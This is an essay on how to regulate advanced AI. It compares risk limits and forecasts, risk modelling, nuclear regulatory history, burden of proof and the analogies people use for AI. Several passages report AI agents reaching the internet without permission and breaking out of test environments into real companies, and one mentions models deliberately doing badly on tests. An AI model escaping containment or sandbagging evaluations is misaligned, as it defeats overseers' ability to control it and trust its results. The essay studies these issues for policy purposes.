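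With a figure this small, a regulator would also have more reason to worry about an error in the calculation than about the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate that a system just meets the limit of one in 800 billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in a million. The possible mistake alone adds a risk of one in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000), which is 800 times the limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued more generally that doubt about a risk assessment often outweighs the risk it estimates, especially for unlikely disasters involving new technology.

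### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates

A company can't prove from its track record that it meets any of the stricter limits. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 100 million years, it would need about 300 million years without one. It has to estimate the risk in some other way, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt anyone can do.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer counts accidents among drivers in the same city. The insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested counting the extinctions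 of animal species, past upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable model of how the event comes about. Astronomers do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. The extended British limit also covers accidents from small to enormous, but no physical law connects a chlorine leak with an AI takeover. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how many calculations a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these predictions far weaker than those about asteroids, and the method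 does not address loss of control.

The remaining option is to rely on personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Group | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above | Median as a yearly chance |
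|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0 | 0.38% | 1% | About 1 in 20,000 |

The last column spreads each median evenly over 78 years. At those annual rates, the experts' median exceeds the British limit of one in 10,000, while the superforecasters' median falls below it. The disagreement matters much less under a stricter limit, because even the superforecasters' median is about 100 times the American goal and nearly 5,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. A regulator applying Russell's limit would reach the same decision using either median. These estimates are four years old, and neither group had seen the AI agents of 2026.

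Narayanan and Kapoor would object to trusting either median. They read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because a forecaster could be superb on elections and still enormously overstate the risk of extinction without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one in a million chance by a factor of 10,000. The two disagree only about very unlikely events, so their scores are nearly identical. Under one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million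 forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. Under another, it would take about a trillion.

The essay also gives reasons to expect forecasters to overstate the risk. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. One popular scoring method imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, so cautious forecasters will lean towards higher figures. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and they can't show that the true risk is below any particular limit.

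Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, drew a different lesson from the same spread of numbers. The paper combined several groups of past events in different ways and got a chance of extinction by 2070 of between one in 10,000 and one in six, or between about one in 470,000 and one in 260 a year over 47 years. Freitas-Groff takes this as a case for concern that does not depend on speculation. The range does support concern, since even the lowest figure is about four times the American nuclear goal. But the lowest figure is also well within the British limit on individual risk, while the highest is nearly 40 times that limit, so a British inspector could not use the range to decide whether to shut a laboratory.

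### Estimating the risk step by step

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that analysts break a potential catastrophe into steps instead of guessing its overall probability in one go. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which specialises in managing AI risk.

An event tree is a diagram that starts with a scenario, such as a company releasing a model that writes convincing phishing emails. It then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the emails, and whether an attacker who gets past them reaches something critical, such as a power grid. Engineers can also build a fault tree, which works backwards from the blackout through everything that could have caused it.

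The analysts then estimate the likelihood of each step. Where they have no data, they ask experts, preferably through a formal procedure in which the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's reasons and revise their answers. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at progressively harder tasks that a language model could do and estimated how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete one stage of an attack. Specialists have relevant experience with that question, which is much narrower than whether AI will destroy civilisation.

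Small errors in the estimates still multiply. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance that somebody adapts the model at 10%, the chance that defences then fail at 1%, and the chance that many people then die at 1%. The combined risk is one in 100,000 a year. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 3,700 to one in 2.7 million. Analysts can give each step a range and have a computer draw thousands of combinations, which shows a regulator how uncertain the result is but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

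This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Extinction by AI has no precedent, but criminals send phishing emails every day, and a company can measure how often its filters miss them. The method suits misuse, where AI changes a familiar danger, but it is much weaker for loss of control, because several of the steps have never happened.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge other limits. An expert's estimate of something unprecedented is hard to check. A general-purpose system could cause harm in more ways than anyone can list, so analysts have to choose which scenarios to examine. As models improve, they may also deliberately do badly on tests, which would corrupt the evidence behind the estimates. Most published work does not yet include such estimates, because companies mainly report capabilities, which leave out who uses a model and how well its targets can defend themselves.

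In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described risk modelling for AI as "nascent". They report some progress, including a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. But they found little guidance on combining test results, incident reports and data on how people use AI into one estimate, and they warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is. The EU's code of practice does not require a numerical estimate, so a developer can describe a risk as "moderate", which a regulator could not compare with a limit of one in 10,000.

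Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, often an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that total risk can then climb without anyone breaking a rule. If a rule allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than the one before, the 25th could be about ten times as risky as the first.

Someone other than the developer would have to check the figures. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Current practice is far from this. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the audit would cover, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Auditors who can only question a model also miss problems they might find by examining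 its inner workings.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators once had the same difficulty. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the likelihood and consequences of a major reactor accident. No American power plant had had such an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that he proposed calculating the chances of failure for thousands of components and tracing how the failures could combine. The idea persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, but he wondered whether they dared attempt it.

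Rasmussen's team published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. The NRC, the commission's successor, calls it the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, meaning an estimate of how likely accidents are, based on how often components fail and the sequences that link those failures. The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people at once. Severe core damage has since occurred about once in 4,000 reactor-years worldwide, five times the estimated rate, although that record includes designs the team did not study.

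The commission's staff had largely agreed with the draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a letter to Rasmussen, Muntzing accepted that the risk was very low and smaller than most others people face, but thought some calculations of an accident's consequences were optimistic. Outside critics were harsher, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They thought the study greatly understated its margins of error.

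On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement on the study, with a covering letter (Hendrie, 1979). In the statement, the NRC conceded that the study's peer review had been inadequate and that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically. It no longer regarded the overall estimate of reactor risk as reliable, though this was the only such estimate for the roughly 70 power reactors then running in the United States.

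The NRC didn't shut the plants down. Their licences rested on the assumed accidents that each plant had to withstand, not on Rasmussen's total. The NRC also kept his method. It told its staff to check where they had relied on the study's numbers, and to use risk assessment for narrower jobs such as comparing new designs, reviewing existing rules and deciding what to inspect. In the same year, on the Lewis group's recommendation, it began a programme to examine mishaps at working plants for signs that a worse accident could happen.

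The accident at Three Mile Island came ten weeks after the policy statement. Touzet and colleagues say it showed the value of Rasmussen's approach, which was better suited than the older analysis to tracing how small failures combine. By the time the NRC issued its policy statement on probabilistic risk assessment (NRC, 1995), it was using the method to judge how serious incidents had been and to certify new reactor designs, and plant owners were using it to look for weaknesses.

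The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for doing so, and that the calculations left out the pools where plants keep used fuel. In a 2000 reply, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, the NRC's advisers acknowledged that the group's author had to work from summaries without access to the full assessments. They wanted the public to have better access to the assessments.

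This history suggests that regulators can be strict with a technology before they have a trustworthy estimate of its total risk. It also shows how estimates can be useful when the total is unreliable. If researchers analyse two AI safeguards in the same way, an error common to both analyses may not change which safeguard reduces the danger more. Researchers could also study real incidents as the NRC studies mishaps, for example by asking how much further OpenAI's agents could have gone at Hugging Face if one more defence had failed.

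But Rasmussen had advantages that AI researchers lack. A reactor has pumps and valves whose failures engineers can count, and a plant keeps roughly the same design for decades. Developers train an AI model instead of assembling it from parts they understand, and they replace it within months. An analyst who spent three years on one model, as Rasmussen's team did on reactors, would finish long after its developer had stopped using it.

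### Proof without a probability

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies submarines using evidence that an inspector can verify, such as a measurement or the test record of a particular piece of steel. The builder must have such evidence that the hull is watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, such as an estimate of the chance that a submarine will sink, because nobody can verify them. Engineers still use probabilities for new hazards that have no past record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

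Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed tests of this kind. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks must show that they would survive a severe recession specified by the regulator.

Some tests for AI companies could work the same way, without requiring anyone to know the probability of a catastrophe. Before Anthropic's models broke into real companies, Anthropic believed that the test environment had no internet connection. An inspector could have checked that by trying to reach an outside website. Inspectors could also try to steal a model's files, or make one safeguard fail to see whether the next one holds.

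For now, these tests can offer strong evidence that a model is contained, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe if it escaped. The Navy understands steel well enough to know how a tested hull will perform at a given depth, whereas a model that behaves well in 10,000 tests may behave differently in the next situation. For that reason, Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that developers can mathematically prove are safe.

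### Who has to prove their case

If a developer can't show that its system meets a limit and a regulator can't show that it breaches one, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Russell would put it on the developer, who could not operate a potentially dangerous system without proof that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the opposite rule, under which the state may not restrict people without proof of danger. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they contrast requiring licences to develop models, which limits people's freedom, with paying for better defences, which doesn't. In the newsletter, they add that officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to those harmed by the decision, such as companies that would lose access to open models.

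If Russell's rule is wrong in a given case, people go without a safe technology. Patients may die because they lack a drug that AI would have found. A requirement that no developer can meet is in practice a ban, and officials might keep it for decades because nobody would see the deaths it caused. If Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is wrong, a catastrophe could happen before anyone has convincing proof of the danger.

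An example with invented figures shows why neither rule is automatically better. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to a million deaths by slowing medical progress, but the extra safety work would cut the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its value. If that chance is 3%, as the median expert thought, the delay saves 2.4 million lives on average (0.03 × 0.01 × 8 billion), more than the million lost. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves only about 300,000, fewer than the million lost. Counting future generations would favour the delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether it reduced the risk at all, since they think restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely.

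Aryeh Englander asked Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a comment on their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), how they could be confident that restrictive policies were likely to increase the risk if nobody could estimate it. He didn't think this justified restricting AI, only that uncertainty could not settle the matter for either side. His point weakens their argument against restrictions, but not their preference for measures that would help whatever the risk turns out to be. Those measures include checks on whether a test system is sealed off, which cost little and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

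American nuclear law did not fully follow Russell's rule either. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* describes a Supreme Court case in which a union challenged the permit to build Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan. The Court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission could let construction start before the commission had conclusively decided that the plant would be safe, because Congress had meant to give it wide latitude with a new technology. The company still had to satisfy the commission before running the reactor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

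A regulator can reasonably let a company build a reactor before proving it safe, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. Until the regulator decides, the company is risking its own money and not the public's safety. AI development has no equally harmless stage, since OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training. A regulator who copied the nuclear timetable would have to ask for some evidence of safety before training began, when the developer knows least about what the model will be able to do.

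## Whether each side picks the comparison that gives its preferred answer

In September 2026 Sam Altman told ministers from the G20 economies that refusing AI would be like refusing electricity. About six weeks later, speaking to OpenAI's staff, he appeared to favour an international inspectorate for AI like the one for nuclear energy. A critic could easily conclude that he picks whichever comparison suits his audience.

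People who accuse each side of picking the comparison that gives its preferred answer usually combine three claims: that people choose comparisons to suit a conclusion they already hold, that the comparison then determines how strict the rules will be, and that comparisons change what audiences think. Each claim needs its own evidence. Selective comparison would matter much less if the comparison didn't determine how strict the rules would be, or if it didn't change anyone's mind.

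### The technologies each side leaves out

Stuart Russell compares AI with reactors, aircraft and medicines, and David Robinson compares it with nuclear power and aviation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found that academic studies of domestic AI safety rules draw on similar examples, including nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Cars and ordinary software rarely appear in such lists.

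Comparing AI with cars would give a different answer. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, roughly one resident in 8,700. HSE would not normally let a chemical works impose that much risk on its neighbours, because its upper limit is one in 10,000 a year. American carmakers also certify their own models instead of waiting for government approval. Engineers do work to strict limits on random failures in a car's electronics, but those failures cause few of the deaths.

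Safety advocates have a good reason to leave cars out, because no car crash kills thousands of people. But Russell's list includes medicines, which also usually harm one patient at a time, so they don't belong there if he chose his examples because a single failure could kill many outsiders. He may instead have chosen examples where governments demand proof of safety before sale, but then he has selected strict cases and can't use them to show that governments are generally strict.

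On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name electricity and the internet as normal technologies in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the same G20 meeting that countries should treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Neither list includes pesticides or medicines. An American company generally has to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a medicine was effective as well as safe. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that critics have complained ever since of a "drug lag" that keeps good treatments from patients.

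Pesticides and medicines are "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because they are ordinary products that people have kept under control. They also spread widely under rules that apply before a product is sold. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they left these products out because they were looking for general-purpose technologies. That justifies leaving them out of a forecast of how quickly AI will spread, but it doesn't explain why the technologies that are best for predicting AI's speed should also be the model for its safety rules.

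These omissions are weak evidence of bad faith. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the strict rules for medical devices and aircraft in the same essay, so they haven't hidden the awkward cases. Huang's list suits his company, which sells chips for data centres, but he may also believe it. To show that someone chose a comparison for its conclusion, a critic would need to check whether they changed the comparison when they wanted a different conclusion. Altman's public record is long enough to try this.

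### Altman's comparisons, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The body would inspect, audit and test only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, according to HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局*. The three said that the risks of the systems then in use were in line with those of other internet technologies, and they wanted projects below the threshold to be free of licences and audits.

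Altman therefore used both comparisons from the beginning, each for a different kind of system. That month he also told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models.

His position in 2025 is harder to defend. *OpenAI's Altman tells leaders regulation 'urgently' needed* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he warned that year that overly tight regulation could hold the United States back in the AI race. AI models had become much more capable since 2023, which by his earlier reasoning should have strengthened the case for oversight. Washington had also become more hostile to regulation. He may have changed his mind about how to regulate, but this episode best fits the charge against him.

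Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate its response to AI. At the G7 summit in June he used electricity again, but only as a measure of scale, saying he expected AI to reshape human life more than anything "since the harnessing of electricity". In the same speech he asked governments to set global standards and not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities*.

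Altman qualified even the G20 remark. Infobae reports that he said electricity had brought complications and taken time to make safe. He added that fire had burned down whole cities before people learned to use it safely, and that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted urgently. According to IANS, he also told the ministers that governments could adopt different regulations, but he called using AI itself non-negotiable.

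Twelve days later Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for the most advanced AI, and supported independent auditors (La Nación's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI*). In the week of 13 October, he spoke to OpenAI's staff about how the race to build advanced AI might end, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) describes one possibility as an IAEA-style body that would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of computing power. The leading laboratories might instead merge, or one company might gain enough power to cut its rivals off from chips, an outcome he called terrible. He appeared to support the international body, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*.

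His statements are mostly consistent because they answer different questions. He compares AI with electricity when he discusses whether a country should use it, and with nuclear energy when he discusses who should supervise its most powerful developers. Someone can believe that every country needs AI and also that its most powerful developers should be inspected.

But neither comparison commits him to a risk tolerance. IAEA inspectors mainly check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country's own regulator licenses its reactors and decides how safe they must be, so a person could support an IAEA for AI and still accept almost any level of danger from a model. The proposal has also put little burden on OpenAI so far, because the body doesn't exist and rival governments would have to agree to it.

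A proposal that Altman and Brockman made on 30 November could cost OpenAI more. They want to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people and to require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying this was "not a natural position" for him. If OpenAI held back a profitable model because of such a limit, that would be good evidence that he accepts conclusions he dislikes when the arguments support them. The announcement alone is weaker evidence, since he said the details were still to be worked out.

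### Why a suspect motive does not refute an argument

Thomas Edison had an obvious commercial reason to call his competitors' high-voltage cables dangerous, but he was partly right about the risk of burying them, and his critics could confirm this by inspecting the manholes. Similarly, anyone can check whether electricity's benefits outweighed its accidents, or whether reactors needed licences from the start, without knowing what Altman or Russell stands to gain.

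Motives matter more when the audience has to take someone's word. If a company says privately gathered evidence shows its model is safe, outsiders can't examine the reasoning. The company's interest in selling the model is then a good reason to ask for an independent check, though it doesn't prove the claim is false.

Both sides of a dispute often have suspect motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body for advanced AI, similar to the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. They may be right, but Meta competes with those laboratories, and Nvidia gains from having more companies to sell chips to. Knowing these motives helps very little in deciding whether the body would make AI safer. It would be more useful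 to ask who could inspect a laboratory and what would happen to one that failed inspection.

### How one comparison can support opposite rules

Examples from Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest that choosing a comparison for AI does not by itself determine the rules, although they write that each analogy "generates its own governance logic". They trace the European Union's checks on high-risk products before sale to the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology. In the United States, the same idea has supported leaving AI models alone and letting each industry's regulator deal with the uses.

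Electricity also leads people to different conclusions. The columnist in The Citizen, a South African newspaper, "desperately wanted Altman to be wrong" about electricity, then decided that Altman was probably right and that this was a reason for strict rules. The columnist complains that the G20 ministers agreed only to review and adapt regulations that no longer suit the technology. Both accept the comparison, but Altman was asking whether a country should have electricity, while the columnist was asking what rules should come with it. Ganesh Sitaraman draws on the same comparison and would consider public utility rules for parts of the AI industry.

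People also draw different conclusions from the comparison with nuclear power. Russell uses it to argue that developers must prove their systems safe. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, uses it to argue that companies should inspect one another. In the Los Angeles Times, he separates two jobs that people call regulation. The first is learning about new risks and sharing that knowledge, as the reactor companies' peer-review institute does. The second is imposing binding rules and punishing companies that break them. He thinks AI executives who ask for regulation mostly want the first, and that a few large American companies should start doing this without waiting for the government.

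Victor's seat on the institute's advisory board may explain why he thought of the nuclear example, but it doesn't make him wrong. His own argument raises a more serious problem. He says that companies regulate themselves partly for fear that the government will impose something worse, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. The institute could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut down a badly run plant. If AI companies have no such regulator to fear, they lack what made self-regulation work in the nuclear industry.

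Narayanan and Kapoor also use the nuclear comparison, although people usually associate them with electricity. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call nuclear power "the right analogy" for accidents caused by otherwise harmless applications of AI. They reject the common comparison to nuclear weapons, except for military AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race in nuclear power because a country that neglected safety would suffer the accidents itself. Public fear of those accidents led to a backlash in many countries, which they say is generally thought to have "severely hobbled" nuclear power.

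They use this to argue that countries competing over AI have no obvious reason to neglect the safety of its applications. The argument assumes that harm stays local, but harm from reactors did not always do so. After Chernobyl, fallout led Britain to restrict the movement and sale of sheep from some upland farms, and some of those restrictions lasted until 2012. The assumption holds less well for AI agents, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

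The backlash against nuclear power can also support either side. Someone who wants lighter rules can say exaggerated fear deprived people of clean electricity, while someone who wants stricter rules can say the industry would have kept the public's trust if it had prevented Three Mile Island. Victor's account of that accident is closer to the second view.

Either comparison can therefore lead to a strict standard or a lenient one. People still have to choose which part of the older technology's history to copy and how much they value the benefits. The comparison does influence which proposals come to mind. Someone thinking about reactors will probably consider inspections and licences, while someone thinking about household electricity will probably consider product tests and circuit breakers.

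### Comparisons that need no close resemblance

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI is software with many uses, which private companies develop and anyone can copy. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that the critics' objection doesn't undermine many of them, because they often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar.

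Comparisons can supply concepts. Some scholars adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack because both would be destroyed. They suggest that rival countries might hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI if each could sabotage the other's AI facilities. For this comparison to work, the reasoning about deterrence must carry over, but nuclear weapons and AI can differ in most other ways.

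Historical comparisons can also show what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One work in the review concludes that rivals will also distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Another describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project, and warns AI developers against postponing safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because competitors would probably be close behind.

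Scholars also use nuclear history to make ambitious proposals for AI seem credible. Governments seriously discussed putting nuclear technology under an international authority in the 1940s, so an equally drastic plan for AI is at least conceivable.

Many of these scholars criticise the comparison Altman prefers. Hatz reports their objections that inspectors can monitor uranium more easily than software, that AI may change faster than an international body can respond, and that no event has united governments about AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. These objections are better reasons to doubt an IAEA for AI than Altman's business interests are.

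Hatz's review probably makes the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is, because it included only works that drew insights from nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. A scholar who examined the comparison and found nothing worth recommending would not appear. The uses that need little resemblance between the two technologies also don't help decide how much risk to accept. A diplomat can learn from the Baruch Plan without knowing how often a reactor melts down, but applying a reactor's accident limit to an AI model requires a much closer resemblance, including some equivalent of a site, a year of operation and a meltdown.

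Nuclear technology is one of many possible comparisons for AI, so a person who has already reached a conclusion can usually find one to match. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and policy, collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like…* (2023), including fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens, and did not claim that his list was complete. He also describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced how lawmakers and courts dealt with the internet. He wants people to keep using analogies, but with more thought.

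### Whether comparisons change what people think

The best-known evidence that comparisons influence opinion comes from experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked nearly 500 students to read a short report about rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one with the same crime statistics that described it as a virus infecting the city.

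The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Among those who had read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer prison sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest of the virus group preferred social reforms such as better schools. That 18-percentage-point gap was larger than the one between Republicans and other participants. When the researchers asked the students which part of the report had influenced them most, about 3% mentioned the metaphor.

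In further experiments, a single metaphorical word produced a similar gap, but a metaphor at the end of the report had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor affected how people interpreted the facts that followed. Most people in both groups still favoured enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). Across four experiments, they improved the design by adding a version with no metaphor, which the original study had lacked, and versions without supporting words, such as the statement that crime was "lurking" in every neighbourhood. In two of the experiments, they asked about people's preferences before as well as after they read the report. Participants became keener on enforcement after reading about crime,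 but the metaphor made no detectable difference.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that Americans' opinions about crime had changed since the first studies, so the old lists of possible answers no longer properly separated the two kinds of policy. They surveyed people on how they now understood each answer, ran new experiments and again found an effect. A single metaphor can probably sometimes shift some people's opinions, but the effect can disappear when researchers change the wording or the questions.

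A 2017 review of 109 studies of political metaphors, by Amber Boeynaems and colleagues, gives another reason for caution. Scholars who analysed speeches and news articles tended to report strong effects, while researchers who measured people's responses found weaker and more mixed ones. Commentators on AI are mostly in the same position as the scholars who analysed speeches. They can't tell what the ministers would have thought if Altman hadn't mentioned electricity.

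In a related experiment on AI, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) asked 260 people to work with what they believed was an AI assistant, although a person secretly operated it. Participants rated it more highly after a description that suggested low competence, such as a comparison with a toddler, than after one that suggested an expert. The less flattering description had probably lowered their expectations. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, and found that calling the same decision-making system an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence" affected how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it.

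Neither experiment tested whether comparing AI with electricity or a reactor changes the risk people will accept, and nobody appears to have published one that did. It would not be hard to run. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about an AI model, then tell some people that it resembles electricity, some that it resembles a reactor, and some neither. They could then ask whether the developer should need approval before release, and what yearly chance of a disaster people would tolerate. They would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first crime experiment, or about 1,600 if the effect were five percentage points.

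The experiment should also include people who hear both comparisons, because most real audiences do. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who heard two opposing descriptions of an issue tended to rely on their own values. Ministers who heard Altman at the G20 meeting had probably also heard the nuclear comparison, and many had advisers and settled policies. They may be harder to influence than students who read about an imaginary city for a few minutes.

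### How to tell a fair comparison from a convenient one

People's motives for choosing a comparison are hard to establish, so testing how they use it is more useful. Someone using it fairly should say in advance which feature justifies it, accept the implications they dislike, and say what evidence would make them drop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor clearly name the feature their comparison is based on. In April 2025 they said that AI resembled electricity because people could control it and would take decades to adopt it, and they have kept to that account. Russell is also clear. He compares AI with nuclear reactors because a failure could be too large to reverse. Altman is vaguer. At the G20 meeting his main reason was the size of the benefits, which is a good argument for using AI but doesn't help decide which safety rules to copy.

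Both sides tend to ignore the implications of their comparison that they don't like. Anyone who wants AI companies to follow the rules for reactors should say whether that includes the rules on liability. Hatz notes that nuclear liability law makes the operator responsible but often limits what it must pay, and the government sometimes covers part of the rest. The United States has had such a limit since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Few people who call for nuclear-style safety at AI companies also ask Congress to cap what those companies would owe after a disaster. They could reasonably leave out the cap, but they would have to explain why they want to copy only the licensing rules.

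Those who prefer the electricity comparison should accept the inspections and product tests that came with electricity, and the decades it took to raise productivity. Infobae reports that Altman told the G20 ministers that within a decade people would simply expect AI everywhere. If AI spreads much faster than electricity did, governments will have less time to learn from accidents, and the comparison becomes a weaker argument for waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent, because they expect the benefits to come slowly too. But they also call nuclear power the right analogy for accidents, so they should explain which uses of AI should need a licence, as reactors do.

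Narayanan and Kapoor have partly said what would change their minds. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They treat the speed at which people adopt AI for important tasks as a key measure, but don't give a speed that would prove them wrong. After the break-ins of summer 2026, they kept their general view but revised their position and proposed standards for developers, which suggests they are prepared to learn from evidence.

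Russell's position is harder to test. A visible accident would support his case, but a long period without one would not count against it, because he argues that a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. He does say that a developer must prove the risk is low enough to satisfy him. But meeting that standard would not show that the nuclear comparison was wrong, just as a safe reactor does not show that reactors never needed a licence.

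Makrehchi proposes five tests that could help both sides. AI would look like earlier technologies if simple trends kept predicting its performance, systems did not substantially improve themselves without human oversight, and shortages of computing power, energy and data continued to limit it. Audits and incident reports would also have to reliably reduce harm, and schools, employers and courts would have to be able to adapt within years. Failures on several tests would be a reason to expect a break with the past.

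The test of whether audits and reports reduce harm bears most directly on the dispute over safety rules, but it needs more data than companies now publish. Anthropic found three break-ins when it first checked its test records, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If better precautions halved that rate, the same number of runs would produce 1.5 break-ins on average, with still about a 19% chance of three or more. Even if the original rate were known exactly, it would take nearly a million runs to have a good chance of confirming the improvement.

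A steady fall in break-ins over that many runs would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect companies to learn from small accidents. If break-ins became more common despite the new precautions, the two men would have reason to reconsider. Russell could object that the count includes only the break-ins someone noticed. To meet the same test, he would have to name a result that could lower his own estimate of the danger.
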